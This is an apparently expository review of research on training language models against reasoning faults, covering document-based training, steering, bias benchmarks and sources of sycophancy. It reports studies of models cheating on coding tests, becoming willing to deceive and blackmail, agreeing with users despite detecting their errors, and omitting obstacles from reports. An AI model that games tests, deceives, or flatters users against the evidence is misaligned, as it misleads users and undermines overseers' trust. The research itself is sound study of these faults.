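Data quality has stronger support. Rewriting the advice accounted for the difference between 19% and 1%, and Anthropic similarly drafted, rewrote and scored its documents in repeated rounds. Tice and colleagues produced nearly 15 million documents, mostly with small or inexpensive models. Google DeepMind's researchers, who trained Gemini on similar advice, recommend reserving the best model for criticizing and rewriting when the budget is limited, because that step seems to matter most.

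Removing a suspected flaw from the training data does not always fix the model's behavior, however. When Gemini did poorly on a test in which it played a therapist to a client with delusions, the Google DeepMind team suspected that too many training replies began by validating the user's feelings. They removed those replies and trained the model again. The retrained model opened with validation 20% of the time instead of 26%, but it confirmed delusions about as often as before.

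The evidence on whether diverse training data helps is mixed. Anthropic added unused tools and more varied instructions to its safety training, and scores on the blackmail tests improved somewhat faster. The effect was small, but the change was easy to make, and the result suggests that the mere presence of tools can keep a model's safety training from carrying over. However, OpenAI's training transferred to code even though it covered only health. Variety in what a reply has to do, such as admitting ignorance, giving a warning or correcting an earlier claim, may matter more than variety of topic.

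The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI's midtraining researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic got large effects from about that many. Baines and colleagues trained models on up to a billion tokens of documents and found that the later fine-tuning examples affected behavior more than large changes in the amount of document text did.

The remaining difference is the training that came afterward, which probably explains a good deal. Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior, so both stages encouraged the same kind of behavior. OpenAI followed its documents with mathematics and coding, which did not reward the model for continuing to use what it had read. In the trait study, the lessons were part of the reinforcement learning, so there was no later training to weaken them.

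*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) shows what can happen when later training works against earlier training. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that present cheating on coding tests as a harmless way to help developers find flaws. They wanted to prevent a known side effect, in which a model that learns to cheat on such tests also becomes willing to deceive and blackmail. The documents seemed to work at first. The model described cheating favorably, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating.

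The model trained on the documents then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had not been trained on them. Its scores for misaligned behavior ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other model. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the broader misalignment, which the belief learned from the documents had failed to do.

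The same method worked in another experiment. When documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character. This would matter for sycophancy because Yao and colleagues found that base models already lean toward answers that someone in the prompt endorses. Documents meant to teach a model to weigh a user's opinion by the evidence for it would have to replace that habit.

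None of the companies varied these factors one at a time across the two methods. An informative experiment would train one model on Anthropic's documents and then give it OpenAI's reasoning training, and train another on OpenAI's documents and then give it Anthropic's safety training. If the outcome depends on the documents, Anthropic's should still help after weeks of training on mathematics. If it depends on the later training, the effects of both sets of documents should fade under OpenAI's reasoning training and last under Anthropic's safety training.

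### No catalogue of faults to compare with

No company has published a comparison between a model trained on a general norm of reasoning and a copy trained to avoid a list of specific faults, such as anchoring and overconfidence. Anthropic's training on test-like cases is the closest to case-by-case correction, but it targets one kind of misconduct. OpenAI compared its trait rewards with ordinary training and with rewards for helpfulness, but not with training on specific faults, so it is unclear whether a well-made list of faults would have generalized as widely.

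OpenAI's method would be easy to adapt. The researchers could replace the trait conversations with others, such as ones where an irrelevant number appears before an estimate, and reward the model only for ignoring the number. The rest of the experiment, including the 53 tests, could stay the same. If training against anchoring also made a model more honest about impossible coding tasks, the generality of the fifteen traits would explain less of their success than it now seems to.

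The companies also graded their own models. Anthropic used Claude to write the scenarios and improve the responses, and measured broad misbehavior with its own automated assessment. Many of OpenAI's 53 tests are internal, and its staff ran the public ones too. Companies have an interest in showing that their training works, although OpenAI did publish the discouraging result on documents. Outsiders can repeat such experiments on open models, as Baines and colleagues did, but they have to guess at parts of the method and expect the companies to have better versions of it.

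The error bars in the trait study reflect variation between test questions but not between training runs, and two models trained in the same way can still turn out differently. The midtraining comparison used one run for each set of documents, so some of its stranger results, such as the benefit of training on documents about bad AIs, could change if the researchers trained the models again.

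## What released models and their internal workings show about common causes

If several reasoning faults share a cause, models prone to one should tend to be prone to the others, and the faults should involve the same parts of a model. Researchers can test the first prediction by comparing existing models' scores and the second by examining the models' internal activity.

### Correlations between alignment tests

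Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment tests covering faults such as deception, sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. They measured how similarly each pair of tests ranked the models, and the average correlation was 0.107. This is small but more than chance would produce, since shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of cases.

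They also found that the single underlying score that best accounts for the differences between models explained 28.2% of the variance. With so few models, such a score typically explains 15 to 21% even in shuffled data, so the result exceeds chance by about 10 percentage points.

These figures support a weak common tendency, roughly as the human studies of biases do. A model's rank on one test is usually a very poor predictor of its rank on another. Some links are stronger than the average, though. For example, scores on the researchers' own test of beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with scores on a test of factual accuracy.

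Even the weak tendency may not come from a common cause. All 13 models come from OpenAI, and the newer ones tend to be better at many things. If OpenAI had fixed ten unrelated faults separately between releases, scores on all ten would have risen together and correlated just as they would if a single change had fixed them all.

### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper and colleagues measured cognitive biases using 220 scenarios written with psychologists. On average, OpenAI's o4-mini was the least biased model, at 17.8%, and the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was the most biased, at 57.3%.

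Larger models did better overall, but size didn't help with every bias. The Qwen2.5 family shows this most clearly because its models differ mainly in size:

| Share of biased answers | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (judging risk by what comes to mind) | 36% | 20% | 2% |
| Confirmation bias | 60% | 5% | 9% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 42% | 24% |
| Framing | 70% | 64% | 44% |
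| Representativeness | 57% | 53% | 60% |

The scoring may understate bias in small models, because it counts irrelevant answers as unbiased. That could make the benefit of size look smaller than it is, but it can't easily explain why availability bias nearly disappeared while representativeness bias did not change.

Some biases occur together. Thirteen of the 45 models gave biased answers to fewer than 30% of the framing questions, and eight gave them to more than 70%. Every model in the first group also showed less prospect theory bias, which is giving losses more weight than equal gains, than every model in the second. The two groups overlapped heavily on overattribution, which is blaming behavior on character. Two models with the same average can have different weaknesses. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 gave biased answers about 18% of the time on average, but on overattribution o4-mini did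 so 34% of the time and GPT-4.1 11%.

The researchers also varied the amount of detail in the prompt. The more detailed versions asked the model to weigh each option and be objective, which is close to stating a general principle. One of these versions produced fewer biased answers than the barest prompt on seven of the eight biases. The rate fell most for availability, from 28% to 13%, but rose for overattribution, from 33% to 45%. The detailed prompts also added background to the scenario, and Knipper and colleagues suspect that this drew attention to the misleading part.

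General practice at written reasoning seems to reduce some biases but not others. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. This version gave biased answers to 14% of the framing questions, compared with 40% for Alibaba's own version of the same size. Both versions gave biased answers to about 27% of the anchoring questions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two versions also differ in other training.

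### One remedy for four families of bias

*CogBias* found a similar split when it tested three models with debiasing instructions, such as to think carefully and use only objective facts. The score for response biases, such as picking the first option on a list, improved by 40.5%. Accuracy rose by 5.9% on social questions but fell by 4.4% on judgment questions, which include anchoring and sunk costs. Errors from how information is presented barely changed.

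The first figure isn't comparable with the others, because it uses a different measure. If a model picks the first option with frequency p, its score is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The models picked the first option about 78% of the time, for a score of 0.44. The scoring formula is slightly off because many questions had more than two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the first one 36.8% of the time and score only 0.74. The directions of the effects are more trustworthy than their relative sizes.

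The researchers then tried steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. For each family of biases, they subtracted the average difference in activity between prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that warned against it. This cut bias by 26 to 32%, but the best settings differed by family. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, social and response biases needed only weak steering in an early-to-middle layer, while the other two families needed steering seven to ten times stronger at the first layer. Steering against judgment biases also lowered the model's scores on 25 ordinary benchmarks by 19.0 points.

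The steering results are weak evidence that the families have different causes. Steering in random directions reduced bias almost as much, and the direction for one family worked about as well on another, so much of the effect may come from simply disturbing the model. The reported similarity of only 0.01 is between steering directions in Llama and Qwen, not between directions for different biases, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to encode the same thing in the same way.

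### Borrowing one bias's remedy for another

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report a steering experiment in which random directions did much less. The team includes the three researchers who compared methods of consistency training, and it used seven of the same kinds of cue, including the user's suggestion and the black squares. For each cue, the researchers found the difference in activity between cases where the model gave in and cases where it resisted. They then subtracted that difference when the model was about to give in, and counted how often the right answer came back:

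| Direction subtracted | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another cue's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

The researchers emphasize that each bias has its own best direction, but the table also shows that much of the effect is shared across biases. After subtracting the effect of a random direction, another cue's direction worked about three-quarters as well as the cue's own on Llama and nearly two-thirds as well on Qwen. The researchers chose the strengths for this comparison to recover as many answers as possible. At gentler settings that left at least 90% of correct answers intact, each cue's own direction recovered only 7 to 20% of the lost answers across five models.

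How much the biases overlap depends on the model. In Qwen, the directions for four of the seven biases were very similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.85 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but in Llama the same four were barely related. Biases that looked alike did not reliably have similar directions. In Llama, the directions for a user saying "I think the answer is B" and for a wrong answer planted as the model's own pointed slightly opposite ways (−0.25), even though both present an option as correct.

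Different kinds of sycophancy also overlap more in some models than in others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with adopting a user's opinion. The internal directions representing these two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Google's Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering against both with one combined direction reduced opinion sycophancy to 14% at best, while adjusting two separate directions reduced it to 7%. Flattery may also be separate. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, could strengthen or weaken sycophantic agreement without affecting sycophantic praise, and vice versa.

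A patch that transfers widely in Qwen might therefore transfer poorly in Llama, and a developer would have to test each new model instead of relying on published results.

### Sycophancy and lying

The strongest evidence of shared mechanisms comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, by how differently they behave when a user asserts something true or something false. A second ranking used true and false statements with no user involved, which Pandey calls factual lying. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads, out of 208, were the same in both rankings, when chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap was 40 to 87%. It was generally smaller, at 25 to 74% in seven models, when the second ranking used lying on instruction instead.

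Silencing the shared heads in Gemma raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model detects the user's error and agrees anyway. Accuracy also stayed the same in Qwen3 8B, but it was 50%, no better than guessing on true-or-false questions, so that result is little evidence either way.

Training against sycophancy left this machinery in place. Pandey's training cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma, but a detector built on the sycophancy signal still identified false statements about as well as before. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B lowered sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

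Pandey describes such training as masking the circuit without removing it. But these heads help the model resist sycophancy, so removing them would make it worse. Whatever overrides the signal may also survive, as the heads that carry cues do after consistency training. That would be more worrying, because new wording could then bring the fault back.

If this account is right, a sycophantic model already detects false claims and needs to learn to use that signal, much as people can know a rule but fail to apply it. Training that strengthened the signal's influence on answers could reduce both sycophancy and other false statements, whether it taught a principle or corrected individual cases. It would probably help less with matters of opinion, where many of the same heads are involved but write an almost unrelated signal because there is no fact to check.

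Shared heads and separate directions are therefore compatible, because the heads that carry several kinds of cue in *Many Biases, One Circuit* could still represent each kind along a different direction.

### When sycophancy arises in training

If all sycophancy had one source, its different forms should appear at the same stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after every stage. Many researchers blame preference training, because raters tend to like agreement. These are the averages over the three families:

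| Form of sycophancy | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a right answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with a user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating or sparing the user in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects. It made the models less likely to abandon right answers but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is hard to explain with a single cause.

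Preference training may still have contributed indirectly, because stronger models that had been through it wrote a sizable part of the example conversations used in fine-tuning. The base models also produced many malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

Yao and colleagues found a different division in 13 versions of open models. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten pairs of such claims, base models and their released descendants ranked the two claims in the same order in 196 of 200 cases. But stating that "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing B, so part of this apparent deference is just a response to B being mentioned.

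Models started giving way in conversation later in training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with conversational training gave up right answers more often than its base model. If the user named another option, most released models gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. Qwen2.5 was an exception, giving up only about a quarter of its highest-confidence answers. So training can produce a model that takes its own confidence into account, although nobody has identified which part of Qwen2.5's training did this.

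Studies differ on how sycophantic base models are. Gupta and colleagues found that four of five base models rarely followed cues, and that in one family the rate of cue-following rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during supervised fine-tuning. In Yao and colleagues' tests, released models switched answers less often than base models when the hint came with the question, because they held their answers more firmly. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned right answers more than half the time. The prompts differed a lot across these studies, and the users in Yang and colleagues' prompts argued and cited sources, so "sycophancy in base models" may not be one measurable thing.

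Other biases probably have several sources too. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces them to human errors in the training text, the design of the models, and biased raters. One example of a design effect is that processing text from left to right can favor some positions regardless of content. The survey also concludes that biases corrected in one context often return in another. A principle taught in documents might counteract habits learned from text, but it would be less effective against a position preference that comes from the model's design.

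### Faults in deployed models

Public reports about deployed models describe real failures but give much less evidence about their causes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This looks like interference between training changes, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison that added the changes one at a time.

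Fixing a deployed model with an instruction wouldn't reveal much about its training either. Suppose an assistant often fails to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file, and adding an instruction to its prompt makes these omissions rarer. The model can evidently report obstacles when reminded. But the instruction doesn't change the model's training, so the improvement wouldn't show which kind of training would have prevented the omissions.

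Two faults that appear together in one model would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a model relied on its first attempts and preferred its own output to better work by people. Both habits could come from giving too little weight to evidence against its current answer. They could also have separate causes. The model might rely on its first attempts because training rewarded quick answers, and prefer its own output because it is familiar.

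Observations like these can't distinguish the effects of training on principles from the effects of patches. Each new model differs from the last in its data, size, rewards and instructions, and companies rarely disclose which faults they trained against. A fault may remain because nobody patched it or because training on a general principle didn't fix it. If a fault disappears, the reason may be a patch, a principle or a more capable model.
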